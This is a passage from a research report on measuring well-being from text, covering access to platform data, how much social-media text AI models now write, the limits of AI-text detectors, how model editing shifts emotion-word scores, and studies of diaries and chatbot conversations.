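Which data are missing can also change. Meta and TikTok have revised their definitions of public data several times since the audit. Each revision could cause a jump in an index, and researchers might notice the revision only by reading the companies' lists of changes. Meta's service also replaces the identifiers of accounts and posts with its own, which makes it hard to link new data to an older collection or to a survey of the same people.

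The EU's route to private platform data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May, mostly about social media. The data expert Katrin Weller said in September that regulators had not approved any, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate Google, but this may only mean that it has applied. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, meet strict data protection standards and apply separately for each platform, but they needn't be based in the EU.

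The EU's Digital Services Act will soon cover more of the text that matters for studying AI. In August 2026, the European Commission placed Reddit and ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules, giving them until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the rules also cover ordinary conversations, which a researcher studying loneliness would want.

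### An archive that ends as chatbots spread

The archive behind the Human Flourishing Geographic Index ends on 12 July 2023, when Twitter discontinued academic access. The index's American data run from January 2013 to June 2023. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so the data cover almost ten years before it and only seven months after.

Few people were using chatbots in those seven months. Pew found in July 2023 that 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. If all of them had become lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, average loneliness among US adults would have risen by only 0.018 standard deviations. No existing text index is known to be stable enough to detect so small a change.

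Musk took over Twitter about five weeks before ChatGPT's release and soon dismissed about half its staff. A change in the tone of tweets in early 2023 could come from the new owner, departing users or weaker moderation as easily as from AI. The Twitter archive is useful for describing trends before chatbots and for testing methods, but it provides almost no evidence of chatbots' effects.

### Remedies and their limits

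Researchers can deal with turnover by following a fixed set of accounts, as Ahnert and colleagues did in Britain, so that new users don't affect the index. Wolf and colleagues' finding that people who joined in the same period behaved consistently supports this approach. But some accounts will stop posting. Suppose half of 1,000 people average 6.5 and the others 5.5. If 90% of the happier half and 60% of the others are still posting three years later, the average rises from 6.0 to 6.1 even if nobody's feelings have changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the 750 who stayed, whose average was 6.1 all along, but then they learn nothing about those who left, possibly because they felt worse.

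Product changes can still distort measurements from a fixed set of accounts, as can people who keep posting but take their worries to a chatbot. Asking people's permission to follow them adds another problem, because people who know researchers are logging their conversations with a chatbot may use it differently (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*).

When researchers must change sources, they can collect data from both the old and the new one for a while. If a forum index averages 6.1 and its replacement 5.8 over the same six months, they can add 0.3 to the new one. This assumes that the difference will stay at 0.3 and that both indexes respond equally strongly to changes in people's mood. Each adjustment also adds some error. If each is off by about 0.05 points at random, four in a row are off by about 0.1 in total. Companies may leave no time for an overlap.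 Twitter announced the end of free access with a week's notice, though academic access lasted a few months longer.

Retraining the scorer helps it handle new slang and changed meanings. Researchers label a fresh sample of posts every year and check whether accuracy has fallen. Rescoring everything with the newest version can introduce errors in the older posts, so it is safer to score neighbouring years with both the old and the new version and check that they find the same change. Retraining also has to be repeated. Google revised its flu model in 2009 after it missed the first wave of swine flu, and the revised model then overestimated flu for two years.

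Placebo topics are subjects that AI shouldn't affect, such as gardening or the weather. If posts about personal life become 0.3 points gloomier in a month when gardening posts become 0.2 points gloomier, a platform change probably explains much of the shift. Subtracting the gardening shift leaves 0.1 points, but this works only if the platform change affected both topics equally. A stable placebo doesn't rule out changes aimed at personal posts, such as new rules on discussing self-harm. Gardeners also write about their feelings, so subtracting may remove part of a real effect. If AI writes many of the gardening posts, it affects the placebo too.

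Comparing the index regularly with a survey can reveal drift from any of these causes, but only if the drift is large enough. With 2,000 respondents each year and answers with a standard deviation of two points, the change between two survey averages has a margin of error of about 0.12 points. A drift of 0.1 points a year would therefore probably go undetected until the second or third year.

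## Text written by models

A regular survey can show that an index has drifted, but not why. One possible cause is that, since late 2022, language models have written or rewritten a growing share of what people post. An index built from such posts mixes the models' tone with people's feelings, and the models' effect on the index grows as more people use AI.

### Four ways model language gets into posts

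Some accounts are automated, and no person writes their posts. These posts don't express anyone's feelings, so researchers should remove them. LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, according to Fortune (2026).

In drafting, a person asks a model for a post and publishes it more or less unchanged. In polishing, the person writes the post and a model improves it, a practice LinkedIn accepts. Both kinds of post have a sender who feels something, but some or all of the words come from the model.

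People can also pick up models' style and use it in their own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people are adopting such patterns even when they speak. A scorer may misread posts that people write themselves in this style, and a detector may flag them as model-written.

Text alone often doesn't reveal whether a model drafted it, a model polished it, or a person imitated a model's style. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where posts in "poetic language" became more common, and any of the three could explain the increase.

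Most machine-written comments on Reddit probably come from people who sometimes use a model rather than from automated accounts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 popular Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. About 2% of active users produced all the comments they identified as machine text, and these comments made up 10% to 40% of what those users wrote.

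### How much of the text models write

The broadest comparison of platforms comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. It analyzed about a million posts of at least 50 words that people saw while browsing between April and June 2026. The table gives the percentage of posts on each platform that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated, as reported by The Decoder.

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
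|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30 | 41 |
| Medium | 28 | 31 |
| X | 9 | 29 |
| Substack | 12 | 10 |
| Reddit | 3 | 13 |

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of human texts. If it misses some AI text, the true shares are higher. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. According to 404 Media, it consists of posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past after agreeing to share their data. People who install an AI detector may have unusual feeds. Feeds also favour posts that attract reactions, so AI text may make up a larger share of what people see than of everything people post.

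In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, an open detector that Pangram helped develop. An author's more AI-like posts drew slightly more comments and reactions than the same author's other posts. EditLens classified 23% of the posts as AI-generated, a smaller share than Pangram found on LinkedIn a few months later.

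Estimates for Reddit are lower. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as machine text only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%. The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, and r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. They found very little machine text in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. They also cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who estimated that models wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts up to July 2024.

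Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, estimated the change in the share of AI text in Reddit communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. Compared with hobby communities, the share rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities, such as r/legaladvice, and 3 to 5 points more in emotional support communities, such as r/GriefSupport. These figures are uncertain because posts in every group came to look less machine-like over the period, with posts in hobby communities changing the most.

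Two studies from the summer of 2026 estimated how much of the open web is written with AI, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the open version of Pangram's detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of pages in all languages contained text that AI had generated or edited.

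Language doesn't explain the difference between the two teams' estimates, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The teams probably differed in how much AI editing a page needed to count as AI text. Bestvater and colleagues' method flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' method flagged pages so much more often that they had to correct their figures downwards. Anyone who wants to use the share of machine text in an index also has to choose how much editing counts.

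### Classifying texts one by one

Most of these estimates come from classifying each text and counting. The share that a detector flags differs from the true share because it misses some machine texts and flags some human ones. Let a be the true machine share, s the fraction of machine texts that the detector catches and f the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = a × s + (1 − a) × f

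and solving for a gives

a = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Wu and colleagues found that EditLens flagged 6.6% of LinkedIn posts written before ChatGPT and 23.2% of recent ones. The first figure gives a false positive rate, f, of about 0.066. The true share of AI-generated posts among the recent ones is then (0.232 − 0.066) ÷ (0.90 − 0.066), or about 20%, if EditLens catches 90% of them, and about 31% if it catches only 60%. The calculation also assumes that EditLens wrongly flags recent human-written posts as often as it flagged the older ones.

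False positives matter most where machine text is rare. Suppose 1% of a forum's posts are machine text, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. It flags 1.9% of all posts, and more than half of the flagged posts are human.

Detectors can also misclassify some people's writing more often than others'. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, a 2026 study of 59,947 Reddit posts, an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI text. Repetitive writing may also be misclassified, because some detectors, such as the Fast-DetectGPT detector La Cava and colleagues used, look for text whose words a language model can easily predict. Fast-DetectGPT flagged posts in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT, many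 of them repetitive and without punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute these posts to early text generators, but teenagers may have written some of them.

Visokay and colleagues estimate error rates separately for different kinds of pages because the rates vary. They estimate false positive rates from pages collected before 2022, when there was little AI text, and detection rates from texts of known origin. Their interval of 22.9% to 24.4% includes the uncertainty in both rates. An index of posts would need separate estimates of these rates for each platform, language and age group.

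Machine-written text is even harder to detect in short posts. La Cava and colleagues scored only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving 9 million of 38 million comments. Many posts in a well-being index are shorter than that, so researchers would have to use longer posts to guess what share of the short ones models wrote. Pangram's figures suggest that this guess would be too high for most platforms.

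### Fitting the whole collection as a mixture

Researchers can also estimate the machine share without deciding who wrote any particular post. They treat the collection as a mixture of human and model writing:

word frequency in the collection = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × model frequency

Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 1% of human posts and 6% of model-written ones. If it appears in 2% of a collection, and a is the share of posts written by models, then 2 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 6, so a is 0.2. A news event can make a single word more common, so researchers combine many words. They take the human frequencies from text written before ChatGPT and the model frequencies from text they ask models to write. They then estimate a by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed collection most probable.

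This method doesn't need a cutoff, but its accuracy depends on the two sets of frequencies. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied it to summaries of Japanese research grants. The average estimate was 0.18 for 2022, when few applicants could have used AI, and 0.39 for 2026. Summaries known to be written by humans averaged 0.15. Part of this overestimate probably comes from fitting each summary separately. Estimates for short texts are noisy but can't go below zero, so the errors push the average up. Fitting all the summaries from a year together would reduce this problem.

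Ibrahim and Zaki applied the same logic to detector scores instead of words. They took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four models each write a matching post for every one. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 units higher than the human ones on average, so if GPT-4o wrote every machine post, each percentage point of machine text would raise a community's average by 0.0248. Scores in advice communities rose by 0.053 relative to hobby communities, which implies 2.1 extra percentage points of machine text. With GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts scored 1.56 units above the human ones, the same rise implies 3.4 points. The estimate therefore depends on which models Reddit users used, which nobody knows.

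### Why the estimates go out of date

Both methods compare today's posts with a fixed idea of how models write, but newer models can write differently. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, Fast-DetectGPT scored a GPT-4o post higher than a human post 97% of the time, but a GLM-5.2 post only 88% of the time. For comments, the figures fell to 79% for GPT-4o and 55–66% for the other three models, where guessing would give 50%.

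The mixture method has the same weakness. In the "crucial" example, suppose new models use the word in only 3.5% of posts. If models wrote 20% of the collection, the word would appear in 1.5% of all posts. A researcher who still assumes 6% would estimate that models wrote 10%, half the true share. People who edit a model's draft, or ask it to avoid typical AI phrases, cause the same error.

If people imitate models and start using "crucial" more often in their own writing, an estimate that assumes their use of the word hasn't changed will overstate the share of text written by models. Bestvater and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent on web pages, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Some of that increase may come from people writing without a model's help.

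A flat estimate of the share of machine-written text is hard to interpret. La Cava and colleagues found that this share was fairly stable on Reddit after the first surge in 2023. People may have lost interest in posting AI text, or they may have posted more of it using models whose text the detector missed.

### What model editing does to signs of emotion

Whether machine text distorts an index depends on how it changes the features that scorers use. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories, some from Reddit. Emotion words became 14% more frequent, first-person pronouns 9% less frequent and contractions such as "can't" 31% less frequent. The stories also became more detached, with more phrases such as "looking back".

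Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third on average. It roughly halved the change in emotion words but barely affected the loss of first-person pronouns. Depressed people tend to use "I" and "me" more than others, so if people polish their posts with a model, depression scores based on these words could fall even though nobody has recovered.

The changes were larger in essays. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how students and three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students and the models received the same feedback. The students usually changed the frequency of emotion words by less than 5%. The models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Even when asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by at least 31%.

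Positive and negative words both increased, but the changes don't cancel out. Suppose 4% of the words in a text are positive and 2% are negative. If positive words increase by 45% and negative words by 31%, the shares become 5.8% and 2.6%. A score that subtracts the negative share from the positive share would rise from 2.0 to 3.2, and a separate index of negative emotion would also rise. The same edits would therefore make people look both happier and more upset.

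Model editing may also weaken the links between people's language and their traits. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), older people used fewer words about the future (a correlation of −0.09), but after models rewrote the texts the correlation was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which could be chance, and the link between religious words and a concern with moral purity did not weaken. A trained scorer would therefore lose some of its predictors and keep others.

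Text that models write from scratch can differ greatly in tone from human writing. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* found that three models used more than twice as many positive emotion words in factual news as human journalists did. La Cava and colleagues found that machine comments on Reddit expressed more admiration than human ones in every kind of community, and more support in most.

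LinkedIn is an exception. Wu and colleagues found that an author's more AI-like posts were slightly less positive than the author's other posts. Moving from the bottom to the top of their AI scale would lower the positivity score by only about 0.04 standard deviations. People on LinkedIn may already write so cheerfully that using a model adds little positivity. A correction worked out on one platform therefore can't be assumed to work on another.

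### How machine text can look like an effect of AI

Suppose researchers score posts for positive tone on a scale from −1 to 1. Human posts average 0.10 and model-written posts average 0.30. When models write 5% of the posts, the index is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.11

When they write 25%, it is

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15

The index has risen by 0.04 even though people's writing has not changed. If the scores of individual posts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the rise is 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the loneliness effect in the deactivation experiment.

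The same effect can hide a decline in people's mood. If the average human post fell from 0.10 to 0.06 over this period, the index would still rise from 0.11 to 0.12. Changes in the models' tone can also move the index. If a company made its chatbot less gushing and the average model-written post fell from 0.30 to 0.20, an index with a 25% machine share would fall by 0.025 even if nobody's mood changed.

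The share of text written by models grows with the use of AI, which makes it a bigger problem than random noise. Because models sound happier than people, the index will rise with the number of AI users, and researchers may conclude that AI makes people happier. If models sounded gloomier than people, the same comparison would suggest that AI makes people less happy.

Researchers often deal with shared trends by comparing groups, such as heavy AI adopters and people who barely use it. Here that makes the error worse. Suppose models write 5% of both groups' posts at first, half the users become heavy adopters, and the share rises to 45% in their posts. If it stays at 5% for everyone else, the share across all users rises by 20 points, but the gap between the groups grows by 40.

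| Group | Machine share before | Machine share after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy adopters | 5% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Light adopters | 5% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Everyone | 5% | 25% | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The difference between the groups' changes is 0.08, twice the false rise in the overall index, because the heavy adopters have nearly all the machine text.

Heavy users of AI also write more. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of authors with the most AI-like writing with the fifth with the least. The first group averaged 5.3 posts over nine months and the second 3.9, so an average over both groups' posts would give the first group 58% of the weight. The first group also wrote less about politics (1.6% of posts, against 5.9%) and more about work. An index could therefore change because of what they write about as well as their tone.

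How much this matters depends on the platform. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison suggests a rise of about 3 points in machine share for advice communities on Reddit, which would raise the example index by only 0.006. According to Visokay and colleagues, the machine share of the open web has been rising by about 8 points a year since early 2025, which would raise the index by 0.016 a year.

### Removing the machine text

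Deleting the posts that a detector flags reduces the false rise in the index, but less so if newer models are harder to detect. Suppose the detector catches 80% of machine posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. After filtering, the machine share is about 1% at the start and 6% at the end, and the false rise shrinks from 0.04 to 0.011. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 50% by the end of the period, 15% of the remaining posts are machine text at that point, and the false rise is 0.027, about two-thirds of what it was without filtering.

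Filtering out model-written text also removes people who use a model to polish every post. Many of them are probably heavy AI users, the group whose well-being a study of AI's effects most needs to measure.

Researchers can use text from before 2022 to measure a detector's false positives, as Wu and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues did, and to see how a platform's users wrote before chatbots. They can't use it to tell how the platform's users would write now without AI, because the users, slang and subjects have changed as well.

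Limiting a sample to people who have verified their identity removes most automated accounts, but it doesn't show whether those people wrote the text themselves. LinkedIn, where people generally use their real names, has the highest share of machine-written text in Pangram's data. Researchers could ask volunteers to promise not to use AI, but they would have trouble checking, and surveys already have the same problem with AI-generated answers.

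Typing records, which an app can collect by logging the timing of keystrokes, are stronger evidence of whether a person composed a text. People who compose a post pause, delete and rewrite, while pasted text appears all at once. This method would still misjudge someone who pastes from their own notes or retypes a chatbot's answer. People who agree to be logged may differ from other users, and knowing about the logging may change how they write. Public posts from before 2022 have no such records, so the method can't provide a baseline from before ChatGPT.

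### Treating the machine share as a variable

Researchers can instead keep all the posts, estimate the machine share in each period and subtract its effect. Rearranging the mixture equation gives

human average = (index − a × model average) ÷ (1 − a)

If the index is 0.15, the machine share is 25% and the average score of model-written posts is 0.30, the corrected average for human posts is (0.15 − 0.25 × 0.30) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10, which is the true value. If researchers put the machine share at 20% or 30%, they get 0.113 or 0.086. An error of five percentage points in the share therefore leaves at least a quarter of the original bias of 0.05. Researchers also need the average score of model-written posts, which changes with each new model and with what people ask it to write.

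Controlling for the machine share in a statistical model can give an imprecise and biased estimate of the effect of AI. If the machine share and AI use rise together with a correlation of 0.95, it is hard to tell which one moved the index, and the uncertainty about the effect of AI is about three times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Errors in the estimated share also leave some of the bias from machine-written text in the result.

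A more modest approach is to calculate how much machine text would overturn a finding. Ibrahim and Zaki studied whether people had stopped asking for advice on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. The number of posts hadn't fallen, but AI posts might have replaced human ones. They calculated that the machine share would have to rise about 5.1 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities before their data could be consistent with the 8.3% fall found by an earlier study. They estimated this difference at 2.1 to 3.4 points, but the confidence interval extended past 5.1 for three of the four models they used for calibration.

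The same calculation works for a well-being index. If text written by models scores 0.20 higher than text written by people, machine text alone could raise the index by 0.04 only if its share grew by 20 percentage points. Researchers who can show that the share grew by at most 5 points know that this growth explains at most 0.01 of the rise, even if they can't tell which posts are machine text. They probably couldn't show that for LinkedIn or Medium.

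### Does chosen wording still express its sender?

Someone might object that much of this text isn't an error, because people can express their feelings in words they didn't write, as they do when they choose a greeting card. On this view, if a person reads a model's draft, thinks "yes, that's how I feel" and posts it, a researcher who deletes the post discards evidence of that feeling.

Two experiments provide evidence for this view. In van Nuenen's, the edited stories kept most of their meaning, with a similarity to the originals of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. In Abdulhai and colleagues', 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model said the essay was less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote without AI.

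However, the heavy users' essays were 69% more likely to take no side on the question. Those people had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The edits to the student essays are clearer evidence because a student and a model were each given the same draft. Models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

The two studies make different comparisons, so they seem to disagree about whether meaning survives editing. Van Nuenen finds that an edited story stays close to the original when compared with unrelated texts. Abdulhai and colleagues find that models changed essays more than people did when editing their own, and mostly in the same direction. For an index, the shared direction matters most. When a thousand people revise their own posts, some posts become more cheerful and others less, so the changes largely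 cancel out, which doesn't happen if everyone uses the same few models.

A sad person who posts a model's version of their sadness is still telling readers that they are sad, and a scorer based on what the writer reports, such as a lost job or sleepless nights, may still detect it. But the same sadness can get a different score depending on whether a model helped with the wording, so average scores could shift as more people use models, even if their moods stay the same. Researchers could measure the difference by taking old posts whose writers had rated their own mood, having current models polish them, and scoring both versions.

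## Journals and prompted writing

Diaries kept for research usually include the writers' own ratings of how they felt, which public posts rarely do. People writing in a private diary also have no audience to impress. Diarists write on a schedule, on dull days as well as dramatic ones, and each diary follows the same person over time.

Following the same people makes small changes easier to detect. If people's life satisfaction correlates 0.8 from one year to the next, following 200 people measures the average change as precisely as questioning 1,000 new people each year, because the stable differences between people cancel out. But the result describes only those 200. Few people keep a diary for months, and researchers often have to pay participants or recruit them through a clinic or an employer.

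### From expressive writing to open questions

Research on private writing began with its effects on health. In 1986 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall had 46 students write on four consecutive days, some about a traumatic experience and others about trivial subjects. Students who described both the facts of a trauma and their feelings about it were in a worse mood straight after writing but visited the health centre less often over the next six months. Pennebaker later helped create the LIWC word counter, partly to find out which kinds of writing helped. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, note that the people who benefit most tend to use more positive words over time, and that their accounts often start out disorganised and become coherent stories. Most of the research suggests that the benefits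 require long-term writing.

Journaling apps moved diary-keeping to the phone, often adding prompts and mood ratings. Survey researchers also began asking people to describe their lives in their own words and using a model to score the answers. Both produce prompted writing, which is closer to a written survey answer than to the text people write in daily life.

### Scoring people's own descriptions

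In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 Americans on Mechanical Turk "Overall in your life, are you satisfied or not?" and the same question about being "in harmony". People answered each question twice, once with ten descriptive words and once in free text, and then filled in a five-item rating scale for each concept. The researchers used BERT to turn the answers into numbers that reflect what words mean in context, and fitted weights to predict the ratings from these numbers. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings for people left out of the fitting.

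| Answers used | Satisfaction scale | Harmony scale |
|---|---|---|
| Free text on the same concept | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ten words on the same concept | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| All four answers | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An older method that ignores context reached only about 0.47 on the free text. The ten words did at least as well as free-text answers averaging about 70 words, which makes them useful for short surveys.

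In earlier studies, people who answered the same rating scale on two occasions gave scores that correlated 0.82 to 0.84 for satisfaction and 0.71 to 0.77 for harmony. The upper limit on how well the text scores can correlate with the scales is the square root of these reliability figures, about 0.91 for satisfaction and 0.86 for harmony. The satisfaction scores are clearly below their limit. The harmony scores are almost at theirs, perhaps because people wrote their answers and filled in the scale in one session, so a good or bad day affected both. Kjell and colleagues use the reliability figures themselves as the limit. By that standard, the text scores roughly reach the limit for satisfaction and pass it for harmony.

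The text scores also distinguish satisfaction from harmony less well than the scales do. People's ratings of the two correlated at 0.85, while the scores predicted from text correlated at 0.96. A study of AI that found a change in one text score would have trouble showing that it wasn't a change in the other.

*Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* (Mesquiti, Cosme and colleagues, 2026) reported lower agreement. Across three studies, scores from models like BERT correlated with questionnaires at 0.16 to 0.63. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 for life satisfaction but only 0.49 for autonomy. Some kinds of well-being are hard to score from text even when people are asked about them directly.

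### Why a direct question works better

The correlation of 0.74 means one free-text answer accounts for about 55% of the variation in people's ratings. In the Facebook study by Bonner and colleagues, predictions of happiness accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and the posts did not significantly improve on predictions from demographic information alone. Kjell and colleagues cite a higher correlation for social media, 0.57 with life satisfaction, but this is still well below the results from direct questions.

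Much of the gap between prompted answers and posts is due to relevance. Nearly every sentence in an answer about life satisfaction is relevant to it, while most posts are about things like birthdays and football. Nilsson, Hellryd and Kjell asked people to write about their activities and also to give words describing their state. The activity words correlated 0.17 to 0.33 with well-being, and the descriptive words 0.39 to 0.63. Posts mostly describe activities. They may also date from months before the survey, whereas Kjell's participants wrote their answers minutes before rating themselves.

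Some of the agreement between written answers and rating scales is weak evidence that either is accurate, because someone who writes "I'm very satisfied" and then ticks 6 out of 7 has given the same judgement twice. If that person is reluctant to admit to being unhappy, both answers will overstate their satisfaction. Kjell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well text and scales agree, not which is more accurate. Direct questions also lack one of the main advantages of posts, which is that researchers can still collect those written in 2021.

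### Following one person over time

Studies of AI's effects need scores that rise and fall with a person's mood. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, tested whether models produce such scores from the essays and feeling words that American service workers wrote for the 2026 competition described earlier. They calculated a correlation between people, which shows whether scores are higher for people who are happier on average, and a correlation within each person, which shows whether scores are higher when that person is happier.

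Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, did the same with 17,051 daily video diaries by 238 people recruited through a World Trade Center health programme. Participants talked for about four and a half minutes a day, for up to 90 days, and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

| Data and method | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
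| Service workers' mood, scored from text | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Service workers' mood, average of last three ratings, no text | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| Trauma symptoms, people new to the model | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Trauma symptoms, later days of people the model was trained on | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The second row shows that a high correlation between people can be misleading. Averaging someone's last three ratings identifies the happier people better than the text does, but it doesn't track changes in their moods at all. In the last row, the model had learned who was generally worse off, but it tracked their daily changes no better than those of people it had not been trained on.

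Even a good model understates changes in mood, because a model trained to minimise its errors predicts values close to the average when the text gives little evidence. With a correlation of 0.58 within a person, a real fall of one point in mood appears on average as a fall of roughly 0.58², or a third of a point. If text responds to lasting changes in the same way, a 0.3-point effect of AI would appear as 0.1 points. Researchers could scale the result up, but they would first need to know that the ratio holds for slow changes. They can't check this with this dataset because, according to Hryhoryeva and colleagues, 92% of the people in its training portion took part in only one two-week period.

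Text was of little use for predicting how mood would change next. A model that included text reached a correlation of 0.32 with the next change in pleasantness, while one that used only the previous rating reached 0.62. The previous rating predicts well because people who feel unusually bad usually feel better the next time. This pattern can mislead studies of AI, since people who start using a chatbot during a bad week will probably feel better afterwards whether or not the chatbot helps.

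Following individuals lets researchers learn how each person uses words. One service worker wrote lists such as "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" but rated the pleasantness of their mood at the midpoint of the scale. A language model gave these lists the maximum score, but chose the midpoint when Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave it earlier entries by the same person. Overall, including earlier entries improved accuracy only slightly.

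Averaging a person's entries reduces random error but doesn't resolve differences in how methods define an emotion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, sadness scores from a language model and from LIWC correlated 0.48 for single days and 0.60 for 15-day averages. For anxiety, the correlation was near zero and did not improve with averaging.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports that language models' ratings of psychological problems from a few minutes of speech correlated 0.42 on average with people's own reports. Close friends, relatives and clinicians agree with people's self-reports about as well.

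The accuracy of happiness estimates from diary text varies a lot from one writer to another. Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, had staff at two Japanese companies write about three lines a day and answer the question "Were you happy today?" from 0 to 10. They trained a BERT model on 92 people at one company and tested it on 11 at the other over six months, alongside a version of Llama that had no training on diaries. The correlation between Llama's estimates and each person's own ratings over time ranged from −0.05 to 0.81. It could not be calculated for one employee, who answered 8 every time. Llama's estimates were off by 1.7 points on average.

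Diarists also tire of writing. From April 2023, five of the 11 employees wrote less often, and one of the five began submitting nearly identical entries and repeatedly rating their happiness at 0. The researchers suspect that changes at work made it harder to keep writing. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, adolescents completed 67% of the surveys when these ran for four consecutive weeks and 51% when they came in separate five-day blocks. If people skip the days when they feel worst, the diary will make them seem happier than they are. A workplace diary may also not be private, and Hayashi and colleagues warn that employees will write less honestly if managers use the scores to judge them.

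### Journaling alone or with a chatbot

Heffner and colleagues compared journaling with talking to a chatbot about the same topics. In the journaling group, 193 Americans wrote for at least a minute on each of 13 topics, including gratitude, regret and a time when they felt depressed. In the other group, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, each on a randomly chosen topic. After every entry or conversation, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

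On nine of the 12 shared topics, people were happier after talking with the chatbot than after journaling. The chatbot's advantage was larger for painful topics. When the topics were ranked by how happy journalers were afterward, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom, the advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step down, or 16 points from top to bottom.

The researchers attribute the difference to the chatbot's tone. GPT-4 rated the sentiment of all the messages, and it rated the chatbot as more positive than the person in 90% of cases. On negative topics, people's messages became more positive as the conversation went on. People's first messages, written before the chatbot replied, were about as long as the journal entries (13 words versus 12) and had a similar tone. This suggests the two groups approached the writing in the same way.

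The paper describes random assignment of topics, but not of people to groups. The chatbot users were older (45 on average, against 37) and less often women (43%, against 62%), but the stronger advantage on negative topics held after adjusting for age, gender, education and depression. The researchers excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chatbot group, some because they hadn't finished all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the remaining ratings are too high.

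The format may explain part of the result. Journalers rated their happiness after writing about a painful memory for about a minute, while chatbot users had several minutes in which their mood could recover. A group that wrote for five minutes without replies would have tested this. The comparison also can't show whether the chatbot raised people's happiness or writing briefly about something painful lowered it.

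The experiment is good evidence that the two activities leave people in different moods, at least briefly. It provides no evidence about the next day or month, and Heffner and colleagues leave open whether the conversations have lasting effects. In the early writing experiments, students who felt worse right after writing seemed better off later, which is a reason for caution about inferring lasting effects from immediate mood. A 12-word entry is also a weak stand-in for keeping a journal. A four-week trial of chatbot use, covered later, is better suited to testing lasting change.

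### Apps that prompt, summarise and rewrite

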